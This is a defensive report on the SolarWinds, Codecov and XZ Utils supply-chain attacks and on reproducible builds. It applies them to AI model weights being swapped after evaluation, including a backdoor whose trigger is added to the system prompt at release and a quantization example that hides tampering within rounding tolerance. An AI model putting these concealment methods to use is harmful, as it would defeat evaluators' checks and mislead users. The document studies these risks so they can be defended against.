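Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them through SUNBURST. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access, so the backdoor could not contact its operators. Only a small proportion of the rest showed any sign of communicating with the intruders' server. The estimate comes from a sample of DNS data, which records the internet addresses that computers look up. SolarWinds has an interest in a low figure, but the US government also concluded that the intruders followed up on far fewer than 18,000 customers, according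 to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*, an entry in a public database of attacks. In April 2021, the US and British governments attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

This restraint helped keep the backdoor secret. Eckels and colleagues describe how its operators could permanently deactivate it on networks that did not interest them. Leaving those networks alone meant fewer places where suspicious activity could give them away.

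Even so, some customers noticed a problem. SolarWinds later identified two support cases that it believed might be related to SUNBURST. It investigated the first with the customer and two outside security firms, but they did not find the cause. The second case, in November 2020, also went unexplained. Wired's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* reports that investigators for the US Justice Department also contacted SolarWinds about suspicious activity on a server and named a file that they thought might be involved. The company's engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, though if they were checking the source repository, the malicious code was not there to find. The exchange tapered off after some weeks.

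FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own network, which investigators traced back to the SolarWinds update. SolarWinds learned of the attack on December 12, 2020, and FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made it public the next day, nearly two years after the earliest access that SolarWinds could later trace. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over their statements about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

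### Building the same program twice

SolarWinds's first remedy was designed to detect source-file swaps like SUNSPOT's. Starting with version 2020.2.4, released on January 25, 2021, the company traced Orion's compiled files back to their source files and compared the hashes of those source files with the repository's. The intruders had also used hashes, checking a source file's hash before each swap to avoid breaking the build. SolarWinds's *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) describes the company's check and the larger redesign that followed.

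The redesigned system builds each product more than once, in separate places. Developers use a standard pipeline, and a validation pipeline, which almost nobody can access, repeats the build without an internet connection. Both pipelines sign a record of every step, so SolarWinds can check whether the same version of the source code produced the same files in each. SUNSPOT on one build server would have caused a mismatch. The system also runs the steps on machines that it creates for a single task and then destroys, so an intruder has no permanent server on which to install something like SUNSPOT and wait.

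SolarWinds also designed the system to guard against dishonest employees. It had more than 500 engineers, and it rejected two commercial build services because developers would have controlled every build step through files in their own repositories. Under its new rule, developers decide what to build but have no say in how the company validates it. An AI company could separate duties similarly, so that people who can write to the weight store cannot also edit the recorded hash of the model that evaluators tested.

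Caleb Queern of the consultancy KPMG said in a webcast, reported by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, that having to corrupt a second build would take an attacker "double the effort", which would be impractical for most attackers most of the time. KPMG had worked on SolarWinds's own investigation, so Queern was not disinterested. The SolarWinds intruders were also not typical attackers. They spent at least a year inside the company before they inserted the working backdoor, which might have been long enough to reach a second build environment if the same accounts gave access to both. A second build adds little protection if one stolen password is enough to corrupt both, and SolarWinds seems to have had this in mind when it gave its build environments separate user credentials with no overlapping privileges.

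The comparison also requires reproducible builds, and many builds are not reproducible, often because they write the current time into the file. Wheeler, who developed the compiler check described earlier, wrote in January 2021 that almost no software could be rebuilt exactly. When SolarWinds rebuilt its Database Performance Analyzer, the Java components came out the same each time, but the Windows installer that customers download did not. The company compares the components and records the installer's hash separately, reasoning that all the code that runs is in the components. This is a reasonable compromise, but an intruder could still add a file to the installer during packaging.

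Parallel builds don't help if the source code is malicious, because every environment will build the same malicious program. XZ Utils, where the attacker was a trusted maintainer, shows how that can happen. For AI models, a more immediate obstacle is the cost of repeating a full training run. Repeating only the last steps, such as quantizing the tested weights, would be far cheaper and would cover the part of the process that matters most for the risk of a model being swapped after evaluation.

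### Codecov: a finished file altered in storage

Codecov sells a service that measures how much of a program's code its automated tests run. In early 2021, many customers used a script called the Bash Uploader to send their results to the company. Their build systems commonly downloaded the script from Codecov's website and ran it immediately.

The attacker needed only one key, a credential for Codecov's Google cloud storage. Codecov had accidentally left it in an inner layer of a packaged copy of its software, published for customers who wanted to run the service themselves. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), the attacker extracted the key and used it to change the script in storage, which users received directly from there. The change was a single line that sent the contents of the customer's build environment to an outside server, including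 any passwords and access keys for the customer's other systems. The script otherwise worked as before.

The altered Codecov script was live intermittently from January 31 to April 1, 2021. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reports 108 separate windows during which it was live. A customer who checked the script only once could have done so while the good version was in place. To be safe, customers had to check each download before running it.

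One customer was doing so. Codecov published the script's SHA-256 hash on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. On April 1 the customer calculated the hash of the copy they had just downloaded, saw that it differed from the published one, and wrote to Codecov, which removed the malicious line. The comparison worked because the stolen key gave the attacker access to the storage that held the script but not to the GitHub page, so the attacker could not update the hash to match.

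| Check | SolarWinds | Codecov |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code in the repository | Nothing to find | Nothing to find |
| Testing the product's normal functions | Orion worked | The script worked |
| Verifying the company's signature | Valid | The script had no signature |
| Comparing the download with the company's published hash | Would have matched | Did not match, which exposed the attack |
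| Repeating the build elsewhere and comparing results | Would have revealed a difference | Unnecessary, since the published hash was enough |

The Codecov attack is much closer than the SolarWinds attack to swapping stored weights. Codecov had made a good file, and the attacker later replaced it in the location from which customers downloaded it. Checking whether the file matched the original was enough to expose the attack, without knowing how Codecov had made the script or what the extra line did. An AI developer whose servers load weights from cloud storage faces the same risk from a leaked storage key. It could use the same defense if it takes the reference hash after any quantization and stores it where that key can't be used to change it.

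The Codecov case gives less reason to expect that anyone will make the check. Codecov had offered a way to verify the script all along, but it admitted that it had not made the method visible enough and that some of its own add-ons for other companies' build services did not use it. The hash was public during the two months the altered script went out, and Codecov's account mentions only one customer who reported a mismatch. People who use an AI model through a company's servers can't make this check, because they never receive the file.

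Codecov's script was also plain text, so anyone who opened the file could have read the added line. People can't spot a change to a model's weights by reading them. After the attack, Codecov set up alerts for any change to the stored script and began replacing it with a signed program. Unlike at SolarWinds, a signature would have helped here as long as the attacker had only the storage key, because they could have changed the file but not signed the result.

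### The cases nobody found

Investigations like these are good evidence of how particular checks fail. CrowdStrike had the SUNSPOT program to study, and Codecov could count the periods when its script was corrupt. Even so, SolarWinds couldn't determine when the intruders first got in or what was in several files they had moved. Much of the published record also comes from the companies that were attacked and the firms that assisted them. SolarWinds repeatedly calls its old build process common in the industry, which is probably true but also makes the company look less negligent.

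The record is much weaker evidence of how often such attacks happen, because survivorship bias leaves out the attacks that succeeded in staying hidden. Outsiders discovered both of these attacks. FireEye traced its own break-in back to Orion, and one Codecov customer ran a check that others were evidently skipping. Otherwise, the attacks would have continued for longer and might never have come to light. SUNBURST's operators had removed it from SolarWinds's build environment six months before the discovery. SolarWinds was concerned that similar tampering might be going on at other software companies. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

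The same bias affects what the known cases have in common. Both SUNBURST and the altered Codecov script contacted outside servers to steal information or take control of other people's machines, which gave investigators traffic to trace. A swapped AI model could do its damage through its ordinary answers, for example by writing insecure code for certain users, without contacting an outside server. Such a swap would leave fewer traces than these attacks, so the lack of recorded cases would be even weaker evidence that none had occurred.

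## A trusted maintainer as the attacker: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools that comes with nearly every Linux system. In February 2024, one of the project's two maintainers, the people who approve changes and publish new versions, published a version containing a backdoor. It would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. The attackers of SolarWinds and Codecov were outsiders, but this maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, already had all the permissions the attack required. The case is therefore the nearest software precedent for an insider at an AI developer who swaps a model after its tests.

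### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the XZ file format with some help in the 2000s and maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan sent him a first patch, a small file of editor settings, on October 29, 2021. A second patch a month later fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Cox (2024) judges in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* that these early patches look fine even in retrospect.

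In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four patches. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologized for the delays and said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. On June 7 Kumar wrote that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest but that health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By June 29 Collin had described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

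Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. But the evidence that one group ran all the accounts is circumstantial. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code) and 307 mailing-list messages, and found several accounts with similarly narrow patterns of activity but no direct link between them.

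By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan was adding changes directly to the repository, and on March 18, 2023, Jia Tan published a first release, version 5.4.2. Two days later, Jia Tan changed the settings of a Google service that automatically looks for bugs in open-source software so that its reports on XZ went to Jia Tan. In January 2024, the project's website moved to a host Jia Tan controlled. Only eight commits turned out to be malicious. Most of the lines Jia Tan changed were documentation and translations, which Przymus and Durieux see as a way to build a steady record without attracting much scrutiny.

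Collin might have had trouble recognizing the campaign, because some of its warning signs are also common in honest open-source work. Andres Freund, the engineer who later found the backdoor, said in *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that pressure to give up control is "a pretty big warning flag", but that open-source maintainers get guilt-inducing messages all the time. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) uses XZ as its example for a system that would combine social and technical warning signs. Przymus and Durieux are more cautious, because an honest, enthusiastic newcomer can look much like an attacker.

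### A payload in the repository and a trigger in the archive

The attacker split the backdoor into two parts. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added the larger part to the public repository, disguised as test data. Developers test compression software on odd and damaged compressed files, and the project had kept a folder of them since long before Jia Tan arrived. According to a note in the folder, people had made many of the files by hand, so there was no better "source code" for them than the files themselves. Two of the new files held the hidden code. They did nothing by themselves, and no test in version 5.6.0 used them.

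The second part was an instruction to extract the hidden code during the build and add it to the program. Jia Tan put this instruction in a build script that appeared only in the release archives, which are the packaged source files the project published for each version. The affected versions were 5.6.0 (February 24) and 5.6.1 (March 9). Building XZ from the repository produced a clean program. A build from the archive was also clean unless it was producing a package for a Debian-type or Red Hat-type system on the most common kind of processor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suspected that the packaging condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

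The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH itself doesn't use XZ. But Debian, Fedora and several other distributions (organizations that package Linux with other programs) had modified OpenSSH to report to systemd, which starts and stops a computer's services. That modification loaded a systemd library, which loaded the XZ library.

A change to systemd nearly closed this indirect route before the attacker could use it. On February 29 a contributor proposed that systemd stop linking its library to XZ's, and the project adopted the change on March 5. Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack. He also reports security researcher Kevin Beaumont's speculation that the attacker knew it was coming and sped up the schedule.

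### Why the extra file raised no alarm

Developers review changes in the repository, where each change is listed separately with its author and usually an explanation. Distributions have traditionally built software from release archives instead. Some projects don't use Git, the standard system for managing repositories, so an archive is the only form of source code every project can supply. Many archives also contain files that the maintainer generates at release time, such as scripts that adapt the build to the user's computer.

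A release archive can contain many files that are not in its repository. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Debian developer Otto Kekalainen (2025) compared the clean XZ 5.8.1 archive with its repository and found that the archive adds more than 80,000 lines, including one configuration script of 26,434 lines. It also adds a genuine, 274-line version of the file that the attacker had altered a year earlier. A simple comparison of the 5.6.0 archive with the repository would have listed the malicious file, but among dozens of harmless files that also belonged only in the archive.

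The file's contents were not obviously wrong either. Jia Tan had started from a standard script and added lines in a notation that is hard to read. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) calls the changes fairly plausible, "in case anyone thought to check". In the thread that followed Freund's message (2024), a poster called sjw pointed out that the repository's list of files for Git to ignore included the altered script by name. That is also normal for generated files.

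Kekalainen concludes that a diligent packager following Debian's best practices could not reasonably have caught the backdoor. The one oddity he found was the script's version number, which was 30, while other packages' copies had numbers like 3 or 5. Comparing the script with a standard copy would have exposed the added lines, but he considers this far too much work to ask of packagers. That is fair for people checking by hand, but a program could do it for every package if somebody first collected the genuine versions.

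Others argued over whether distributions should stop using the archives. In a Debian discussion, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat said the attacker would then have put the trigger in the repository too. Another participant replied that more developers now build and test from the repository, so more people might have run into the trigger. A commenter called mdeslaur (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, thought the mismatch between the archives and the repository had helped, because it made the malicious code easy to spot once people were looking.

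A second piece of sabotage, this one in the repository itself, supports Bernat. A commit to XZ's build settings contained a stray full stop that made a test program invalid. As a result, the build silently left out a security feature, as if the computer didn't support it. According to sjw, this affected only version 5.6.1 and a build method that no distribution was known to use. Although the full stop was in plain view, Cox thinks that Collin probably approved the change without noticing it. Building from the repository would have removed a good hiding place, but people would still have had to notice sabotage in the visible code.

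Another option is to keep the archives and have someone else re-create them from the repository. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, did this for five packages he had released himself. He gave up on XZ 5.8.1 because he didn't know how to set up an earlier version of Arch Linux, the distribution Collin seemed to have used. He knew of nobody who made such checks routinely. Reproducible builds alone would not have helped distributions that started from the corrupted archive.

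### Discovery and spread

Freund works on the database PostgreSQL at Microsoft. He was measuring a tiny difference in its speed, which required an otherwise idle machine, when he saw the OpenSSH server using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, pointed to XZ's library but couldn't identify the functions involved. Freund told the podcast that the usual story, in which he noticed his logins taking half a second longer, is a myth.

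Freund wrote in a comment under *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that he then remembered an odd warning from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. It had appeared in his automated tests a few weeks earlier, after he had updated some packages. He timed the logins only later and found that they took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay helped him tell when the backdoor was active, since the backdoor switched itself off when he started the server by hand or used certain debugging tools. At first he blamed Debian, because the code in XZ's repository didn't reproduce the problem.

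Users of Red Hat's distributions had already reported the Valgrind errors by March 4. Jia Tan, who by then handled the project's bug reports, used these first warnings to improve the backdoor. On March 8 Jia Tan committed a supposed fix as a distraction. The next day Jia Tan made the real fix by replacing the two test files, saying that the originals contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed within hours.

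Freund privately alerted Debian and other distributions on March 28, 2024, 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0, and published his findings the next day. By then the backdoor had reached Debian's unstable and testing versions, Fedora's development version and version 40 beta, and openSUSE. These were mostly pre-release systems that few organizations would run on important servers. Jia Tan had pushed for wider adoption, emailing a Fedora developer about including the new version and asking Ubuntu on March 28 to adopt 5.6.1. Debian reverted to an older version that day and later shut down its build machines to rebuild them in case the backdoor had spread there.

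Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. On May 29, 2024, Collin published a clean release, 5.6.2, and a review of the project's code. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, who may have been one person or a team. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case that was last updated in July 2026, Mastronardi (2026) argues that nobody may ever do so.

Withdrawing the releases did not remove every copy. The security firm Binarly reported in *Persistent Risk* (August 2025) that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made software environments, still contained the backdoor. It searched only a small part of the library and found more than 35 affected images, including those that other people had built on top of the Debian ones. Debian's maintainers declined to remove their images, which they regard as "historical artifacts", according to TechRadar's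 *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. Binarly concedes that the practical danger is limited, because an attacker would need the secret key and network access to a machine running OpenSSH from one of these images. An AI developer that withdrew downloadable weights would have the same trouble removing copies and models that others had fine-tuned from them.

### Relying on side effects

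Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". He was running a pre-release version of Debian on an idle machine and had turned off the processor's short speed boosts, which made the spikes in activity last longer. He said an open web browser would have hidden the spikes on most computers. Kekalainen expects that the backdoor would have stayed undetected for months or years if it had not caused a slowdown.

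The symptoms also came from defects that the attacker could fix. Version 5.6.1 was an attempt to stop the Valgrind errors. The delay came mostly from a slow search through the computer's memory, and a more efficient search might have removed the clue that started Freund's investigation. If Beaumont is right about the schedule, the attacker ran short of time to refine the code. Unexplained anomalies deserve attention, since they exposed an attack that had got past code review and packaging, but relying on them works best against careless or hurried attackers.

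A swapped AI model might not cause even this kind of anomaly. A model's speed depends mainly on its size and design, and hardly at all on the values of its weights, so an altered copy with the same design would run just as fast and use the same amount of memory. Its answers might change, but models' answers vary anyway. Freund could also trace the heavy processor use to a particular file because he could inspect all the software. A customer who noticed something odd about a model on a company's servers would have to report it to the company, and the report might reach the person who swapped the model, as happened at XZ when a report reached the attacker.

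### An attacker with the authority to publish

Collin's statement *xz backdoor* says that Jia Tan created and signed both corrupted archives. The signatures were valid and correctly identified who had made the files. SolarWinds had signed a backdoor unknowingly, whereas at XZ the signer was the attacker. Access controls also worked as designed, since Jia Tan had permission to change the code and publish releases. On the day of the disclosure, Liguori (2024), replying to Freund, warned people not to trust older archives from the project's website either, because someone with the signing key could have altered them. Collin later clarified that only he had access to the main site and that he had made every archive that carried his signature.

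An employee whose job is to prepare a model's weights for release would be in a similar position. A rule that only authorized staff may sign and deploy weights would not stop this employee, who is authorized. Comparing the file's hash with the hash the evaluators recorded would help only if a second person did it and could block the release.

XZ had a second maintainer, Collin, but Jia Tan did not have to wait for his approval. Kekalainen notes that the commit with the malicious test files went straight into the main code without review. Jia Tan could also make, sign and publish the archive, and answer complaints about it. An AI developer can divide these tasks among several people more easily than a volunteer project can. It also knows who its employees are, while Collin dealt with Jia Tan only online. Vetting would make it harder to join under an invented identity, but it would do less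 to stop a real employee who changed sides after years of honest work.

### Expected differences in a model release

Everyone expected the XZ archive to differ from the repository, and the attacker took advantage of this. AI developers also expect differences between the model they test and the one they serve. Each of the changes below has an innocent purpose, and most change the hash of at least one file.

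| Change before release | Usual reason | How a second person could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Makes the model cheaper to run | Repeat the conversion from the tested weights and compare |
| Splitting the weights into different files | Fits them to the serving hardware | Reassemble the files and compare the numbers |
| Merging a separately trained addition into the weights | Simplifies serving | Add the two sets of numbers again |
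| New system prompt, input formatting or filters | Adapts the model to a product | Read the changes, then test the whole system |
| Further fine-tuning | Corrects a late fault | Test the new weights |

Quantization may hide tampering better than XZ's generated files did. The XZ archive contained extra files, but a reviewer could still compare the rest with the repository line by line. Quantization can alter nearly every number in the model, so a reviewer may have no unchanged part to rule out.

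For example, suppose a tested weight is 0.137 and the served version can store only multiples of 0.05. Rounding to the nearest multiple gives 0.15. If an insider ships 0.10 instead, a check that accepts any difference smaller than 0.05 will pass it, because it differs from the original by only 0.037. Repeating the conversion gives 0.15 and exposes the change. This requires the exact tool and settings and, for some methods, the sample data used to decide how to round. Without a record of these, a developer might be unable to repeat the conversion exactly, much as Josefsson failed to re-create the XZ archive, and could not tell whether a mismatch came from tampering or from a different tool version.

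An attack on an AI model could also use a split design. The tested weights could already contain a backdoor that stays inactive during the evaluations, and an insider could add the phrase that activates it to the system prompt at release. The weights would still match their recorded hash. To rule this out, the record of what the evaluators tested has to include the system prompt, the formatting files and the serving code, and any change to these after the tests needs its own review.

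## How often software can be rebuilt bit for bit, and what that catches

SolarWinds now builds its products twice and compares the results, and an AI developer could similarly repeat a quantization to check whether anyone had tampered with the first one. Both checks work only if the process is reproducible. Volunteers have worked for more than a decade to make ordinary software builds reproducible, and have measured how often they succeed. Success rates are now high for some large collections of software and very low for others. There is much less evidence that the method has caught real attackers.

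### From Bitcoin and Tor Browser to Debian

Bitcoin's developers were among the first to use reproducible builds, from about 2011. Several of them built the program separately and signed the resulting hashes, so that an attacker who hacked one computer could not slip in code that stole users' coins. Tor Browser, which conceals who its users are and where they connect from, adopted the approach in 2013. Debian's developers held their first session on the subject at their conference that year, according to *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk by a Debian developer who has worked on the problem since 2014. Members of the Debian community launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015, and it later spread to other open-source software.

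Under the project's definition, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate identical copies of the specified output. The software's authors or distributors decide which features of the environment have to match and which outputs count, so they can make compromises. In April 2026, Reproducible Builds (2026) reported that Arch Linux had published a reproducible version of its Docker image. To make it reproducible, the developers had to remove the keys that the package manager needs, so users can't install packages until they restore the keys.

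### How a rebuild works, and why honest builds differ

When one of Debian's machines builds a package, it writes a file that records the versions of the tools and components it used. A rebuilder reads this file, fetches those versions from an archive, installs them in an isolated environment and runs the build again. It compares the result with the package on Debian's download server. If the two differ, a tool called diffoscope unpacks both, layer by layer, and shows where they differ.

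Most differences have dull causes:

| Cause | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The build writes today's date into a manual page | Give every build the same fixed date |
| File order | Two disks list the same files in different orders | Sort the list first |
| Paths | The binary contains the name of the folder it was built in | Use the same folder, or remove the name |
| Parallel work | The build joins pieces in the order they finish, or records the number of processor cores | Join them in a fixed order and leave the number out |
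| Randomness | The compiler puts a random number into the program | Fix the number, or choose it when the program starts |
| Signatures | Each build creates a new signing key | Compare the files without their signatures |

Developers look for these faults by provoking them. The project's disorderfs tool, for example, deliberately returns files in an unusual order.

In the best measurement, timestamps account for a smaller share of mismatches than Levsen's slides suggest. The slides list timestamps six times before any other cause. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, took 17 snapshots, dated 2017 to 2023, of the packages behind NixOS, a Linux distribution. In 2024 they rebuilt the packages and compared each one with the original official build. Of the 86,317 mismatched packages they could analyze, 14.8% contained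 a build date. Recorded environment settings and random build labels each affected 2.2%, and details of the build machine's operating system affected 1.3%.

Together these four causes explained only 19.7% of the mismatches. The share for dates is probably low partly because the Nix build system already gives builds a fixed date. The researchers also searched for the text "2024", which would miss a date stored as a count of seconds. Even so, most mismatches had no cause that a program could easily identify, so someone would have to investigate them by hand to rule out tampering.

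### Measured rates

Debian publishes two measures of reproducibility. One is a stress test that builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions, with results tabulated in Reproducible Builds' *Overview of released suites*. The other comes from a newer service, described by Levsen, that tests whether the packages Debian ships can be reproduced. Fedora gave a rate in a proposal to change its packaging rules. The figures for Python packages and Android apps come from papers summarized in Reproducible Builds' July report (2026), and the Docker figure comes from a paper in its February report (2026).

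| Software | What people rebuilt | Identical | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13, stress test | 37,587 source packages, Intel-type processors | 96.9% | Reproducible Builds |
| Debian's testing version, May 2026 | Shipped packages for Intel-type processors | 97.2%, with 512 source packages failing | Levsen |
| Debian's testing version, May 2026 | Shipped packages that suit any processor | 98.3%, with 419 source packages failing | Levsen |
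| NixOS packages, 2017–2023 | 709,816 package builds | 69–91%, depending on the snapshot | Malka and colleagues |
| Fedora, 2025 | Packages, number not given | 90% | Fedora |
| Python packages, 2026 | Rebuilds from a set of 12,180 popular releases | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the tool | Reproducible Builds |
| Docker images, 2026 | About 1,120 images that would build, from 2,000 code repositories | 2.7% | Reproducible Builds |

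According to the project's Reproducible Builds (2026) report for May, only Debian's check of shipped files can reveal a compromised build machine, because the stress test doesn't cover those files. For Debian's 2019 release, the stress test reproduced 93.8% of source packages, but an early check of the shipped files, reported by Packt Hub, matched only 30,885 of 57,448 packages, or 54%. By May 2026 the gap between the two measurements had nearly closed, though security updates lagged behind. Levsen gives 82.7% for security updates to Debian 13 on Intel-type processors, although only 15 source packages had failed.

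The NixOS figures rose over time, except in June 2020. An update to pip, Python's standard installer, changed how it compiled files, and the share of Python packages that were reproducible dropped to 6%. It was above 98% by April 2023. Packages written in Haskell, another programming language, stayed near 60% throughout. The improvement was largely accidental. Malka and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen fixes, and 93 did not mention reproducibility. In most cases somebody had just updated the package.

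The Go project, which controls its whole set of build tools, has gone further. Since version 1.21, anyone can reproduce Go's official downloads on any type of computer, and the project publishes the results of a daily rebuild. Cox (2023) explained in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* that replacing the binaries but not the source would be the least visible way to attack an open-source project.

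Andrew Ayer, a programmer who runs an independent check, describes in *verifying go reproducible builds* how checking even Go's builds took some guesswork. Google had accidentally built one version for ARM processors with a different setting from all the others. Ayer also had to strip Apple's signatures from the Mac files before comparing them. The code for doing this was written by Google, and at first Ayer could not tell whether it might strip out a backdoor too. Ayer later learned enough about the file format to be confident in the code.

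Python packages and Docker images do much worse. In the Docker study, Solarin raised the rate to about 21% by changing the build settings. For Python, Dietrich and colleagues wrote a tool that ignores differences it can show to be harmless, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used equivalent source code. Ignoring such differences is a sensible response to low rates, but an attacker can study the rules for doing so. Malka and colleagues think looser standards may be unnecessary, since exact matches are achievable at scale.

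Builds also become harder to reproduce over time. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, checks whether apps can be reproduced when it publishes them. Nanni and colleagues later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% of the total passed again. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. Anyone who wants to repeat a build years later has to keep the inputs and tools as well as the hash.

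### Debian makes it a condition of release

On May 9, 2026, Debian began to block new packages that cannot be reproduced and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". The blocked packages can no longer move from the unstable version into testing, which becomes the next stable release. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* gives mid-2027 as the expected date of that release.

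Gevers invited maintainers who can't fix a package to apply for an exception to the rule, and packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now. Levsen regards reaching 100% reproducibility as "a political decision and nothing technical", and has suggested that the release after next should contain no unreproducible packages in its main collection.

Fedora's steering committee accepted a proposal, called a *Change*, under which packagers should expect their builds to be reproducible. The proposal sets a target of at least 99% of packages. Fedora does not block packages that fail, but volunteers file bug reports against them.

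### Who actually compares the results?

Reproducibility protects users only if somebody other than the original builder repeats the build. In the ideal that Malka and colleagues describe, several independent parties build a package and publish signed hashes, and a user's computer installs the package only if enough of the hashes match. An attacker would then have to corrupt several builders in the same way.

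Few parties run rebuilding services. Levsen counts about five for Arch Linux, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora, and asked the audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him. These services can also be only partly independent. In Fedora's *F43 Change Proposal*, a participant said that much of the work ran on a cloud account sponsored by Meta, and that several separately managed services would be useful.

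Most users' computers don't check the results either. A Debian user can install a small program that checks, but it only lists the unreproducible packages, which numbered 60 out of 2,268 on Levsen's example system. Malka and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, nobody had built the infrastructure for users to require matching builds before installing software.

In *Lila*, Malka and Engelen (2026) try to recruit more builders with a system that lets a Nix user's computer send in a signed hash whenever it builds something. The system has collected more than 150,000 reports, though it still relies on a single central server to gather them.

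Other researchers want to avoid the second build. Kettle, described in the project's May report, builds software inside a protected part of a processor, which signs a record of the source, tools and output. Users then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the company running the build. Ron and Monperrus run the compiler in a way that produces a mathematical proof that it turned a given source into a given binary. Either method could help with software whose builds never match.

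### Would it have exposed SolarWinds?

Rebuilding Orion on a second machine and comparing the results should have exposed the SolarWinds attack, provided that the intruders couldn't reach that machine and it took its source code from the repository, not from the infected server. The build also had to be reproducible, or engineers might have attributed the difference to a timestamp. Because Orion's source was private, only SolarWinds or an auditor it trusted could have run the check. Similarly, if an AI developer keeps its weights secret, only the developer or an auditor it trusts can check them.

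Innocent mismatches can hide tampering. In May 2026, 512 source packages in Debian's testing version for Intel-type processors already failed to reproduce, so a mismatch caused by tampering with one of them would not have stood out. It would stand out in a package that had always matched, and Debian's new rule would now stop that package from entering testing automatically, provided the rebuilder was not compromised too. People running the unstable version would already have received the tampered package.

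Nobody discovered the SolarWinds, Codecov or XZ compromises by rebuilding the software. One group, Ohm and colleagues, has used rebuilding to search for malicious files. They examined about 12,500 Python packages that include precompiled cache files, and investigated by hand the cache files they could not regenerate from source. They found no malware, according to the Reproducible Builds project's March 2026 report.

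### The dispute over XZ Utils

An ordinary rebuild would not have caught the XZ backdoor, because a second machine starting from the same corrupted archive would have produced the same corrupted program.

In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) proposes a different comparison, between XZ built from the maintainer's archive and XZ built from the snapshot that GitHub automatically makes of the repository. Harmless differences between the archive and the snapshot shouldn't affect the compiled library, so if the two libraries differ, something in the archive has changed the program.

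This spares packagers from reading the differences by hand. NixOS could not simply switch to building XZ from the repository, because it needs XZ very early, to unpack the tools that such a build requires. Malka therefore suggests building XZ a second time, once those tools exist.

When Malka tried this with a clean version of XZ, the two libraries were identical. They were also identical with the backdoored version, because the backdoor did not target NixOS and was not added to its builds. The libraries differed only after Malka set a variable that made the build look like one of the backdoor's targets. The library built from the archive was then 258 KB, compared with 210 KB for the other, and contained a function associated with the backdoor.

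Malka admits in a footnote that the unmodified check would have found nothing and that the title is "a little bit catchy". The experiment is still good evidence that the comparison could have worked on a distribution the attacker was targeting, but weak evidence that NixOS would have warned everyone else.

The method also depends on where the attacker put the trigger. If Jia Tan had placed it in the repository, as Bernat suggested an attacker would do once distributions stopped using archives, both builds would have contained the backdoor. The method needs packages that reproduce exactly, as XZ did in all 17 of the NixOS snapshots but GCC did not from 2017 to 2021.

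A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, preferred to avoid needing the archive. The tool that requires XZ needs it only for a test, so NixOS could first build an untested copy of the tool and then compile XZ from the repository. This would have kept the trigger out, but it would take considerable effort for each such package. PostgreSQL takes a third approach and makes its release archives reproducible, so anyone can confirm that they came from the repository. This works only if each project's maintainers adopt it, and a malicious maintainer could decline to.

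Debian has begun to audit the step before the build. A service called Debaudit, announced in March 2026, checks whether Debian's source packages faithfully represent the original source or Debian's own repository. In January, a contributor wrote on Debian's mailing list (2026) that about 8% of the original archives in Debian's unstable version could not be proven to match the ones their projects had published. The system could trace about 75% of source packages to a repository, but not the remaining 7,000 or so. This would catch someone who altered an archive on its way into Debian. It would not have caught a faithful copy of Jia Tan's archive, because the copy would have matched what Jia Tan had published.

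### What a match proves

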